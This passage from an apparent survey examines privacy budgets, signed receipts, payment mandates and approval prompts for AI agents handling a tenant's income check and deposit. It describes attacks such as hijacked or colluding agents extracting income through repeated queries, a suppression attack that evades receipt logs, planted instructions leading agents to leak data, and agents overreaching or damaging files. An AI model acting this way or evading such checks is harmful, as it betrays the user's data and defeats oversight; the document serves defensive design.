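Δᵢ measures how easily the attacker can distinguish the two summaries from read i. It is 0 if they look identical and 1 if they always differ. The second part is negligible. In it, q·N/2^κ is the limit given earlier on the chance of guessing a reference, and ε allows for any weakness in how SecureClaw generates references. The sum and q·N/2^κ are each capped at 1.

The limit is the sum of the summaries' Δ values, so small leaks add up. If each summary has a Δ of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 after five reads. After ten it reaches 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The theorem also requires that no summary depend on private data from an earlier read, so SecureClaw restarts the numbering of stand-ins such as EMAIL_REF_3 at every read.

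SecureClaw's summaries follow fixed rules, so Δ is always either 0 or 1. Ma and Schmid measured it on 122 pairs of records that each differed in one private detail:

| Private detail that differed | Δ |
|---|---|
| Email address, bank account number or web address | 0 |
| Text after the first 512 characters of a field | 0 |
| Items after the eighth in a list | 0 |
| Free text within the first 512 characters | 1 |
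| Subject line of an email | 1 |
| One of the first eight items in a list | 1 |
| Name of the other party in a payment | 1 |

The average was 0.287, but it depends on how many pairs of each kind the researchers included, so it doesn't mean that 29 per cent of private details leak.

The same measure works for the income check. Δ should be 0 for any two tenants on the same side of 3,600 euros, and it has to be 1 for a tenant who earns 3,500 and one who earns 3,900, because tenants agreed to reveal which side they are on.

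### PlanTwin's disclosure budgets

A disclosure budget limits how much an intermediary reveals over many calls. *PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets a cloud model plan work on private files without seeing them. The model gets a description of each file in broad categories, such as "document", "recent" and "restricted". It can then request operations from a fixed list, and local software carries them out.

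PlanTwin assigns points to each part of a description and limits the total for each file. A file's general type counts for 0.5 points, its specific role 2, its sensitivity 1, its age 0.5, each label for its contents 1, and each link to another file 3. A description of the tenant's bank statement with its type, role, sensitivity, age and two content labels would total 6 points. If the limit were 8, PlanTwin would refuse to reveal a link to the tenancy application as well, because that would bring the total to 9. Repeating something the model already knows adds no points.

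An experiment shows why such a limit is needed. An attacker saw the description of one file and had to pick out the real file from 15 candidates:

| What the attacker used | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 6.6% |
| General type | 33.5% |
| Type and specific role | 78.6% |
| Type, role, content labels and sensitivity | 94.1% |

With 30 candidates, the full description still identified the file more than 88 per cent of the time. Broad categories that seem harmless individually can therefore identify a file when combined. However, the experiment set no budget for the attacker, so it doesn't show whether PlanTwin's limits are low enough to stop the attack.

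Plans got worse when the budget was cut by half or more. The researchers scored plans from 0 to 1 by how well the chosen operations matched the expected ones. The score was 0.801 with either the normal budget or three-quarters of it, but fell to 0.639 with half and 0.513 with a quarter. In a run of 58 tasks that shared the same running totals, the average score fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, but the score for coding tasks fell from 0.753 to 0.520 because they repeatedly used the same files. By the end, the run had used up the budgets in all ten subject areas, and PlanTwin had excluded eight files completely.

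No password, key or other listed secret reached the cloud model in any of the tests. That is good evidence that PlanTwin removes the secrets themselves, but little evidence about what the model could infer from the descriptions.

The costs are also rough estimates, as Yu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their proofs about linking sessions and accumulated disclosure assume that each cost is at least the natural logarithm of the number of values that part of the description can have. There are six general file types, and ln 6 is about 1.8, but the default cost is 0.5. The default costs therefore don't meet this condition if the files are of more than one type.

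The point at which PlanTwin starts refusing requests may reveal how sensitive a file is, because limits can vary with sensitivity. Yet PlanTwin does not count refused requests against its budget, on the grounds that a refusal releases no new information. A safer budget would count refusals too, or treat them as private in the way GAAP does.

### MNC's typed releases

Another approach is to prepare several possible disclosures and release the least revealing one that is sufficient for the task. *MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to messages between AI agents. For the income check, the candidates might be the full bank statement, the monthly income and "condition met". MNC first removes candidates that break the rules or don't give the recipient enough information. It then chooses the remaining candidate with the lowest estimated risk, which here would be "condition met".

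Each release comes with a contract that states its purpose, its recipient, the fields it may contain and how long it remains valid. The contract also states whether anyone may forward the release, log it or save it in an agent's memory. The application or whoever sets its policy writes the contract, so the receiving agent can't widen what it allows.

Xu and colleagues tested MNC in 600 runs on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Five automated attackers tried to guess a private fact from the agents' messages, tool calls, logs and memory. One also had access to failures, budget decisions and the type of release. The researchers measured how much more often the best attacker guessed correctly than an attacker given only the public result.

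This gain was 32.6 percentage points when the agents shared everything and 3.5 points with MNC. The agents also completed more tasks with MNC, 56.7 per cent compared with 37.3. A comparison system that could send only short receipts also had a gain of 3.5 points, so most of the privacy benefit seems to come from short, fixed messages and not from the contracts.

The contracts restrict how a message can be used after it arrives. In a separate test with the same messages, MNC allowed 0.4 per cent of forbidden uses, such as forwarding a message or reading it after it had expired, while a system that only rewrote the text allowed 99.9 per cent. This control works only inside the system, not at the letting agency.

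A version of MNC also keeps a running total of the estimated risk. The next table shows the effect of different limits:

| Risk budget | Tasks completed | Best attacker's gain | Runs with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 points | 4.7% |

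Raising the budget from 1 to 2 increased the leakage without helping the agents complete more tasks. No run exceeded its budget, but the best attacker still gained something at every budget level because the budget measures estimated risk, not what a particular attacker can infer. A better attacker might gain more than the five tested.

### When an error has to be useful

An agent that receives only "refused" has no basis for choosing whether to wait, ask the tenant for permission or give up. SecureClaw's refusals therefore include a broad type of action, a reason code and a suggestion, such as saving a draft for the user to approve. The refusals come from fixed templates and contain nothing SecureClaw looked up in the private records.

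Ma and Schmid measured how much these suggestions help. On 50 attacked tasks from Agent Security Bench, the agent completed 86 per cent with them and 70 per cent without. On 30 tasks in the style of AgentLeak, it completed 66.7 per cent with them and 40 per cent without. No attack succeeded in either case. The samples are small, and the researchers did not measure what the reason codes might reveal over many requests.

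A reason code is safest when it depends only on things the agent already knows, such as a missing recipient in its own request. "Permission expired" is also fairly harmless, since it describes the permission and not the bank records. But a code such as "two employers found" would help the agent fix the problem by revealing something private. The intermediary could show that message on the tenant's phone and send the agent only "tenant must act", provided the agent can't read the phone's screen.

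### New sessions and cooperating agents

A limit of one question per session doesn't protect the income if the agent can start 14 sessions and record the answers. Renaming the records each session offers limited help. PlanTwin gives every file a new random name in each session, but Yu, Wang and colleagues accept that a rare combination of categories could still reveal that two descriptions belong to the same file. The intermediary has to keep the running total for the income across all sessions and preserve it through restarts.

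Several agents can divide the questions among themselves. If 14 agents each choose one threshold without communicating, they can narrow an income to one of 15 ranges of about 1,100 euros each. If each agent sees the earlier answers before choosing its threshold, they can find the exact amount. Limiting the number of questions per agent does not stop such a group, and an attacker may be able to create new agents cheaply.

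Honest recipients can also learn too much by combining their answers. If one letting agency learns that the tenant earns at least 3,600 euros and another learns that the tenant earns less than 4,000, together they can narrow the income to a 400-euro range.

Answers about different things can also reveal sensitive information when combined. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether agents reveal sensitive conclusions that can be drawn only by combining several tools' results. In one task, the agent had to check whether an anonymised record matched the result of an identity check. GPT-5.4 replied only that they matched, while Qwen3-32B completed the task but also disclosed that the record concerned custody and a court outcome. A budget that tracks each record separately would not account for the harm from combining them.

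*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) studies how much an observer can infer about users from records of their agents' tool calls. It recommends returning less data, deleting the records sooner and making them harder to link across services. Reducing linking limits what an observer can infer, but the intermediary itself has to link requests to enforce a budget that covers all agents and agencies.

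A shared budget also creates problems. One agency could use it up with repeated requests, which would block the tenant's next application. The refusal would reveal to the next agency that somebody else had made requests. A common list of thresholds avoids both problems because it needs no running total. If every agency must choose from the same four amounts, all the agencies and agents together can learn only which of five ranges the tenant's income is in, as long as the income stays the same.

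## What does a receipt prove?

The letting agency never sees the tenant's bank records, so it has to rely on the receipt that comes with "condition met". A receipt for the income check might have six fields:

| Field | Example | What people can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Compare this tenant's monthly income with 3,600 euros, for this letting agency | The tenant can compare it with the permission they gave, and the agency can see whose income the answer concerns |
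| Policy version | Version 14, with a hash of the rules | An auditor can find the rules that applied and test whether they allowed the request |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42 | The agency can reject an old answer, and the tenant can see whether the permission was still valid |
| Request identifier | A random number that works once | The agent can match the receipt to its request, the agency can spot a receipt it has already accepted, and an auditor can look up the tenant's approval |
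| Outcome | Condition met | The agency gets its answer, and the agent can choose its next step |
| Signature | Made with the intermediary's private key | Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the other five fields |

If the operation field didn't name the tenant, the tenant could send the agency a receipt for a better-paid friend.

A receipt has to identify the version of the rules that applied when the decision was made. *CATP* (2026), a design for authorising and auditing agents' actions, copies the hash of the rules into the receipt from the decision's log entry. If the intermediary instead hashed its current rules when someone requested a receipt, the receipt for an old decision could identify rules that did not exist at the time.

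Some designs put much more in a receipt. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling what agents do, also requires the identities of the user, the agent and any approver, the details of the action, and the context the session had accumulated by then. It requires receipts for refused actions too. All this would help an investigator inside the company that runs the intermediary. But the context could include private data, so the letting agency should get a shorter receipt.

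### Approved, performed, correct, and nothing else done

A valid signature shows who issued the receipt and that its contents haven't changed since. It doesn't make the contents true.

The intermediary's signature is weak evidence that the tenant approved the check, because it proves only that the intermediary recorded an approval. A signature from the tenant's own device, such as the signed grant in SUDP, is much stronger evidence. An auditor can use the request identifier to match that signature to the receipt.

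An approved operation may never take place. *CATP*'s receipts record what the system decided, but *CATP* acknowledges that they cannot independently prove what the computer then did. *Beyond Memory* (2026), which deals with storage for long-lived agents, points out that a system may sign a receipt just before its database cancels the change. For the income check, the bank could at least confirm that the intermediary fetched the records.

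A signature alone does not show that the result is correct, because an intermediary with a faulty program will sign wrong answers too. An auditor needs the transactions and the exact program to find the mistake, and attestation can identify the program.

In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) examined what evidence an auditor needs in simulated sales between AI agents. They listed 12 claims, such as one about the seller's profit, and checked whether each kind of record contained enough information to settle them. Ordinary signed receipts settled none of the claims. Receipts that also gave the auditor the private details settled six. A full set of records, including the signed plan of the experiment, settled all 12, as expected, because they designed the full set for those claims.

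No single receipt can show that the intermediary did nothing else with the bank records. To find missing receipts, an auditor needs a list of the expected operations, drawn up in advance. Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 planned sales before any began. Their software confirmed that the set was complete when it had all 30 receipts, and returned "inconclusive" when they withheld one.

An intermediary could similarly account for every permission the tenant has given. But if it secretly copied the bank records, no list would show the copying. Zhu and Chang accept the same limit in their system, which can't detect a sale that somebody withholds from it.

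### Notarized Agents: the receiving service signs

A receipt's value as proof depends largely on who signs it. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent carries out each tool call and signs a receipt for it. The language model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't invent a tool call and back it up with a valid receipt. However, whoever operates the software can forge receipts. The same key both signs and verifies receipts, so a letting agency that could check one could also forge one.

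Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service that receives the agent's call should sign instead. He compares this to a notary, who is present at an event but independent of the people involved. His protocol, Sello, would work like this if the tenant's agent requested an income check:

1. The tenant's agent gets an authorisation token that contains the tenant's public encryption key. The token's issuer signs it, so the agent can't substitute a different key.
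2. The agent sends its request and the token to the intermediary, which is the receiving service here. The intermediary verifies the token and carries out or refuses the request.
3. The intermediary writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, hashes of the input and output, and the result, which is "success", "error" or "denied".
4. It encrypts the receipt with the tenant's key and signs the encrypted version with its own.
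5. It files the receipt in a public log. Independent witnesses also sign the state of the log, so the log's operator can't quietly change or remove an entry.
6. Later, the tenant uses a hash of the token to search the log, checks each receipt's signature and its place in the log, and decrypts it.

Someone who steals a service's signing key can put any date on a forged receipt. Sello therefore checks whether the key was still valid when the log accepted the receipt.

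Creating and checking a receipt takes little computing time. In Figuera's tests, a service took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took 0.28 milliseconds to check one. These figures don't include the time it takes to send the receipt to a real public log.

Even though entries are encrypted, anyone can see which service signed an entry and the hash of the token. An observer could tell that the same token had produced receipts at both a bank and a debt adviser, but not whose token it was. Anyone who holds the token, including a hijacked agent, can find all the entries that belong to it.

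The main weakness of receipts is that an agent leaves no trace if it avoids the services that issue them. Figuera calls this the suppression attack. For example, a hijacked agent could send the tenant's passport scan to a criminal's server, which wouldn't file a receipt. An empty log could therefore mean that the agent did nothing or that it used only services that don't issue receipts.

Figuera suggests that selected services could file regular signals during a session, so a gap would show that somebody was blocking them. He has not built this, and it wouldn't reveal a message to the criminal's server.

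The log can also omit receipts from its response. If it holds 20 receipts for a token and returns ten, all ten pass every check. To detect the omission, the tenant would have to download the whole log and search it, or have services file each receipt in several independent logs.

A dishonest service can also sign a false receipt. In the income check, the intermediary does the work and signs the receipt for it, so Sello protects the tenant from a dishonest agent or agent operator but not from a dishonest intermediary. If the bank signed a receipt for each request it received, the tenant could compare those receipts with the intermediary's.

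Figuera states that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they have no reason to. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, customers could pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems could settle only with those services. The last option seems the most practical, since services that want to be paid would have an immediate reason to sign receipts.

### How a hash can reveal the income

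An auditor may later want to check that the intermediary used the right income, so the intermediary could put a hash of the income in the receipt. Even though nobody can run a hash function backwards, the letting agency could recover the income by hashing every possible amount and seeing which one matches. If the income is a whole number of euros from 0 to 16,383, a laptop can hash all 16,384 amounts in a fraction of a second. Recording the income in cents would raise the number to about 1.6 million, which is still far too few to keep the income secret.

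Zhu and Chang avoid this problem with a keyed hash and a fresh secret for each value:

c = HMAC-SHA256(n, tag ‖ length ‖ x)

Here x is the private value, such as 3,900 euros, and n is a random 32-byte secret. The tag identifies the kind of data in x, and the length prevents two different inputs from producing the same text. The receipt contains only c. To test a guess about the income, the agency would also have to guess n, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

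The intermediary encrypts x and n for the auditor, who can recalculate c and compare it with the receipt. The intermediary can't later pretend that it used a different income, because it can't feasibly find another pair of values that gives the same c.

Each receipt needs a new n. If the intermediary reused one, two receipts for the same income would contain the same c, so anyone who compared them would learn that the income hadn't changed. Anyone who learned n from one receipt could also test guesses against every other receipt that used it.

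In another test, Zhu and Chang withheld all the encrypted private details of their 30 sales. Their software could still confirm that no receipt was missing, but it returned "inconclusive" for claims such as the seller's profit. The letting agency could similarly check the signature but not the calculation. In the test, one operator held all the keys, including the auditor's. A real service would need an independent auditor to hold that key.

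Sello uses plain hashes of inputs and outputs, but it encrypts them together with the rest of the receipt. The hashes become a risk if the tenant decrypts a receipt and forwards it. For example, if the bank's output were only a monthly income in a known format, the recipient could find it by hashing each possible amount until one matches.

The auditor can repeat the calculation only while somebody still has the bank records. *Proof-of-Retention* (MacMillan and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a way to check that organisations keep the data behind such records. When two organisations share data, a broker hashes the data together with each of several random numbers and stores the hashes. An auditor can later send one of the numbers to an organisation, which can calculate the matching hash only if it still has the data. Each number can be used for only one check, because the organisation could save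 its answer and then delete the data.

MacMillan and Krishnan have not built or tested the system. The tenant would be safer if the records stayed at the bank and an auditor fetched them with the tenant's permission than if the intermediary kept copies.

### When nobody knows whether the payment went through

Suppose the intermediary asks the bank to pay the tenant's 500-euro holding deposit to the letting agency, then crashes before the bank replies. After it restarts, its records show that it was about to pay, but not whether the bank made the payment.

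If the intermediary reports "failed", the agent may ask to pay again, and the tenant could lose another 500 euros. If it reports "paid" but the bank never received the request, the agency may let the flat to someone else. The only accurate report is "unknown". The intermediary can issue another receipt with the same request identifier once it finds out what happened.

Uncertainty about an income check is less serious, because repeating the check on the same records reveals nothing new. The distinction matters most for operations that change something.

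*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker that handles this kind of crash for agents that manage cloud servers. Before the broker acts, a separate service reviews the agent's proposal and signs a certificate for it. The certificate specifies the exact operation, the policy version, an expiry time and a single-use nonce. The broker checks that the request matches the certificate and that neither the rules nor the server's condition has changed since the review. It also checks a central counter, which administrators can raise to cancel all outstanding certificates.

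The broker then reserves the nonce in a database before it obtains a temporary credential and carries out the operation. It refuses a second request with the same certificate, even if the first attempt failed. In a test, it refused all 1,000 reused certificates.

The broker also records refusals and attempts separately. If a check fails, it signs a "decision record" that names the check, and it doesn't send the operation to the outside service. If it contacts the service, it signs an "outcome record" with the start and end times and the result. An auditor can therefore tell whether the broker refused a payment or the bank rejected it.

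To recover from a crash, the broker uses an idempotency token, an identifier that stops the same operation from happening twice:

token = H(certificate identifier ‖ nonce)

The broker sends this token with the operation, and the outside service stores it. After a restart, the broker can ask the service whether it has carried out an operation with that token. If the bank supported such tokens, the intermediary could find out whether the 500 euros had gone through, without risking a second payment.

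He and Yu simulated 50 crashes. In 25 of them, the broker crashed before it contacted the outside service, and nothing changed at the service. In the other 25, the broker crashed during or just after the call, then used the tokens to find and record the correct outcome every time, with no duplicates. With only 25 such cases, the true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

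When a service can't look up an operation by its token, He and Yu treat the certificate as used and require a new one. This stops the broker from retrying automatically, but it doesn't rule out a double payment. The new certificate has a new nonce and therefore a different token, so the bank wouldn't recognise the second payment as a repeat. Somebody has to check the tenant's account before approving the second payment. He and Yu's outcome records list only success and failure, so an intermediary that adopted their format should add "unknown".

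### Signed mandates for agents' payments

Payment companies are already working on standards for such records. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It uses "mandates", which are signed authorisations for an agent to buy something. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may make a particular purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it.

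If the tenant paid the holding deposit through AP2, the letting agency would first sign an offer that named the flat and the price. The tenant's phone would show the offer, and the tenant would approve both mandates. Each mandate contains a hash of the signed offer, so nobody can use the Payment Mandate for a different flat. Afterwards, the agency would sign a Checkout Receipt and the payment processor would sign a Payment Receipt. Each receipt includes a hash of the corresponding mandate.

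As in Sello, the parties that receive the agent's requests sign the receipts. In a dispute, an investigator can recalculate the hashes and establish what the tenant approved and how the agency and the processor responded. The records can't show that the flat matches its description.

AP2 also requires a signature method that includes randomness, to prevent anyone from guessing an offer from its hash. The payment companies get only this hash, which keeps the details of the purchase from them. Some signature methods always produce the same signature for the same text. With one of those, the same offer would always have the same hash, and somebody could look it up in a table of known offers.

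Version 0.2, from April 2026, lets an agent buy things while the user is away. The tenant signs an "open" mandate with limits, such as a list of permitted agencies and a maximum price. The agent then signs the final mandates with its own key, and the seller and payment companies check them against the limits. These mandates are weaker evidence of approval, because the tenant agreed to the limits and not to a particular flat.

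Receipts are weak evidence when a purchase's outcome is uncertain. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives a Checkout Receipt only two possible statuses, "Success" and "Error". The agent may try another purchase only after an error receipt. If no receipt arrives, AP2 in effect treats the outcome as unknown, and the agent must not try again. But this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and AP2 counts the agent as a potential attacker, so the payment companies have to refuse repeated use of a mandate themselves.

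Researchers found ways to reuse mandates in AP2's first version or attach them to a different transaction. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) proposes extra checks at the time of payment to prevent both. Version 0.2 of AP2 added defences against reuse.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2 and rated eight of them high risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built a test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

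Many of these attacks work without forging a signature. Text planted in a listing or a tool's reply can mislead the agent before it prepares the mandate, and if the user then approves the wrong purchase, every signature is still valid. Aviv and colleagues therefore conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a transaction matches what the user intended.

The standards are still changing. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards such as passkeys. Mastercard has contributed a related system for recording what users approved, and representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing both (see Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026)). EMVCo, which maintains standards for card payments, is working on a way for the companies involved in a payment to find out what the customer authorised.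 PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that these companies don't routinely exchange this information today.

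## What should happen when the intermediary cannot return a result?

Sometimes the intermediary has no result to sign. The bank may be offline, the tenant's permission may not cover the request, or the payments may not show clearly what the tenant earns. The intermediary then has five options, starting with the one that asks least of the tenant:

1. Fail closed: refuse the operation because a check has failed or could not finish.
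2. Abstain: withhold an answer that could be wrong, even though every security check has succeeded.
3. Offer a safer alternative: refuse, and suggest something the agent may do instead.
4. Ask the user: put the decision to the tenant and wait for a reply.
5. Hand over the task: stop, and let the tenant finish it without the agent.

The intermediary must fail closed by default. If it went ahead whenever a check crashed, an attacker could bypass the check by crashing it. The executor in Ma and Schmid's SecureClaw refuses if any of its eight checks fails.

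The intermediary should abstain when it is allowed to give an answer but can't do so reliably. Returning "condition not met" in such cases would make a claim about the tenant's income, and an eligible tenant could lose the flat as a result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reports uncertainty separately from a negative result. It compares an agent's next action with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". In the tested version, "unknown" blocks the action just as "violation" does, but the record still shows that evidence was missing.

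How sure the intermediary has to be depends on what mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, L the cost of a wrong answer and c the cost of giving none. Answering is worthwhile only if:

(1 − p)·L < c

Suppose that wrongly calling the tenant's income "steady" would cost 4,000 euros in unpaid rent, and that giving no answer would cost 200 euros in delay. Then the intermediary should answer "steady" only if p, the probability that this answer is correct, is above 95 per cent. The agency would bear the first cost and the tenant the second, so they should agree on the threshold before the check runs. They also need a tested estimate of p, because the confidence figure a language model produces may be wrong.

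### The tenant's check, case by case

The intermediary and the tenant's phone can work through the possible problems in this order:

| Problem | Immediate response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation fails | The phone withholds the key to the bank records, so the check never starts | The phone tries another approved server. If none passes, the tenant proves their income in another way |
| The policy is silent | The intermediary refuses for now and shows the exact request on the tenant's phone | The tenant allows it once or refuses. No reply counts as a refusal |
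| Records are missing | The intermediary returns "check not completed" | It retries a few times if the bank is offline. Otherwise it asks the tenant for another source, such as payslips |
| The answer is uncertain | The intermediary abstains and returns "check not completed" | It tells the tenant what is unclear. The tenant can add documents or ask an accountant for a letter |

If attestation fails, the phone shouldn't offer a "continue anyway" button. Few tenants could tell whether the failure meant an attack or a late update, and most would be tempted to continue because they want the flat.

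A policy may not cover a request, for instance when the agency asks about the past 24 months and the tenant has agreed only to a check of current income. The agent can't settle whether to allow the request, since a hijacked agent would claim that the tenant had agreed.

Missing records are dangerous because the calculation may still produce a number. If a tenant who earns 3,900 euros a month changed banks and one of the last three salaries is in the other account, the average comes out at 2,600 euros. The intermediary therefore has to check that the records cover the whole period before it does the calculation.

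Missing records and an uncertain answer get the same code so that the agent can't tell them apart.

### Suggesting something safer

An intermediary that refuses a request can suggest another way for the agent to proceed. SecureClaw's refusals included suggestions such as saving a draft, which helped the agent complete more tasks without letting any attack succeed.

The refusal rates help explain the gains. On the 50 tasks from Agent Security Bench, the refusal rate fell from 30 to 8 per cent, so the agent seems to have found acceptable actions more often. On the 30 AgentLeak-style tasks, the rate rose from 60 to 66.7 per cent, yet the agent finished more tasks. This suggests it recovered after being refused. Recovering took about one extra tool call for every three tasks. With so few tasks, these explanations are tentative.

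When the intermediary refuses a request, it can suggest an alternative without weakening the protection, because whatever the agent tries next has to pass the same checks. A good alternative reveals less than the original request or is easier to undo. For example, if a tenant's agent tried to email a bank statement to a letting agency, the intermediary could refuse and suggest requesting an income check instead.

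### Rules that decide when to ask

GAAP stores one permission for each pair of data item and recipient, and its list starts empty. If the tenant agrees to share their phone number with the letting agency, GAAP records "phone number, letting agency, allow" and doesn't ask again. It also stores refusals, so a hijacked agent can't repeat the same request until the tenant gives in. The tenant can also allow a disclosure once, or revoke a permission later.

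GAAP also prompts the user when a plan needs a data item that GAAP doesn't have. The user can type in the value or decline. An optional search tool looks for the value in the user's files, but the user has to confirm what it finds before GAAP stores it.

In tests by Stanley and colleagues, storing users' decisions cut the number of questions per task from 1.9 to 0.8, not counting requests for permission to show data to the language model. Conseca, which lets a model write the rules, asked 0.2 questions of all kinds per task, but it often classified a disclosure as safe without asking the user. The weakness of GAAP's approach is that a permission the user grants carelessly stays in force.

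Wang (2026), in *AESP*, applies fixed rules to payments. AESP is a protocol for agents that spend cryptocurrency, and it runs eight checks before it involves the user:

1. The amount is within the limit for one payment.
2. The time is within permitted hours.
3. The recipient is on the approved list.
4. The blockchain is on the approved list.
5. The type of operation is on the approved list.
6. The agent has paid successfully under this policy before, if the user wants to review first payments.
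7. Enough money would remain in the account.
8. The payment fits the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

If a payment passes all eight checks, AESP approves it automatically. Otherwise the request goes to the user, who can approve, reject or change it before it expires, by default after 30 minutes. A 500-euro holding deposit could fail check 6 because the tenant's agent has never made a payment. The tenant would then have to approve it.

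A user can have several policies, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them, so one loose policy can allow payments that the strict ones would reject. AESP therefore requires a fingerprint or face scan to raise a budget. The user can also freeze an agent, which cancels its waiting requests and blocks new ones.

Wang has published a plan for testing AESP but no results. Wang expects AESP to block at least 90 per cent of unauthorised requests without human help. But the published procedure sends every request that fails a check to the user, so it is unclear which ones AESP would block by itself. Wang also concedes that an attacker could trigger 50 requests in half an hour so that the user stops reading them, and AESP has no limit to prevent this.

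Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, discusses skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. Metere argues that if a person has to approve every irreversible action, they will end up approving everything without looking. In this design, an unchecked skill needs a decision on each such action, while a skill that a trusted reviewer has checked can perform the actions on its declared list without asking. A component that Metere calls the broker makes the decisions, under one of four policies:

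- Deny all: the broker refuses every irreversible action. This also applies if nobody has set a policy.
- Written policy: the broker follows rules in a file that the agent's model can't reach.
- Interactive: the broker asks a person, and refuses if no reply arrives in time.
- Webhook: the broker passes the decision to a remote service that holds the operator's policy.

The income check could combine two of these. A written policy would permit the check at 3,600 euros for the named agency, and the intermediary would ask the tenant about anything else.

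### Checking that actions match approvals

Metere also proposes a test to run after an agent has finished. The test compares the state of the files or accounts before and after the run and lists every change. The changes must match one-to-one with the actions that the log records as approved and carried out.

The test raised no false alarms in 5,400 simulated runs without a fault. Metere then ran 5,400 more for each of four faults: a change nobody had approved, a log entry for an action that never happened, an approved action that silently failed, and an approved action that hit the wrong target. The test caught every one. This is expected, since the test's definition covers exactly these faults, but it shows that the program applies the definition correctly.

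The test compares only the type of action and its target. If the tenant approved 500 euros for the letting agency, it would catch a payment to a different account but miss a payment of 5,000 euros to the right one. It also can't detect someone reading data and passing it on. The test suits the deposit much better than the income check, which changes nothing at the bank.

### Do people read what they approve?

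All these designs eventually rely on a person to read the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, a coding agent, and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

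Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own files, because they worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is weaker evidence, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. They evidently read the plans, though they may reject them out of dislike rather than because they are dangerous.

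*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both. Since the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often approval prevents harm.

People without a software background did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The study's 113 participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on actions that a model had flagged, and a third first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money or reading private information.

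The group that decided on everything blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions, the group with the model blocked 53.9 per cent, and the group that wrote its own rules blocked 39.6 per cent. The gap between the first and third groups was statistically reliable, but the gap between the second and third was not after correction for multiple comparisons.

Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to later prompts. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 unrequested actions. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the reason.

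One of the seven actions was to read the user's recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget. In the group that decided on everything, 12 of 34 people (35 per cent) approved it. In the group with rules, 15 of the 23 people who saw the prompt approved it. Strict users had already chosen "never" and so saw no prompt, which inflates that rate. But across all 35 people in the group, the agent still read the transactions for 17 (49 per cent).

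Yan's participants caught far more than Anthropic's testers, but they read plain descriptions instead of commands and saw at most 18 prompts, so the two results don't conflict. Together, the results suggest that people can provide a useful but unreliable check on a few understandable requests. A firm rule such as "never share my transactions" would protect the tenant more than a rule to ask each time.

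Past approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a permission system should not treat it as a stable preference. An intermediary that learned from the tenant's approvals could permanently allow something the tenant approved only because they were tired.

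### Fewer and clearer prompts

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows that better approval prompts help. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so a user who sees a conventional prompt has no reason to refuse.

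They showed requests of this kind, mixed with harmless ones, to 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
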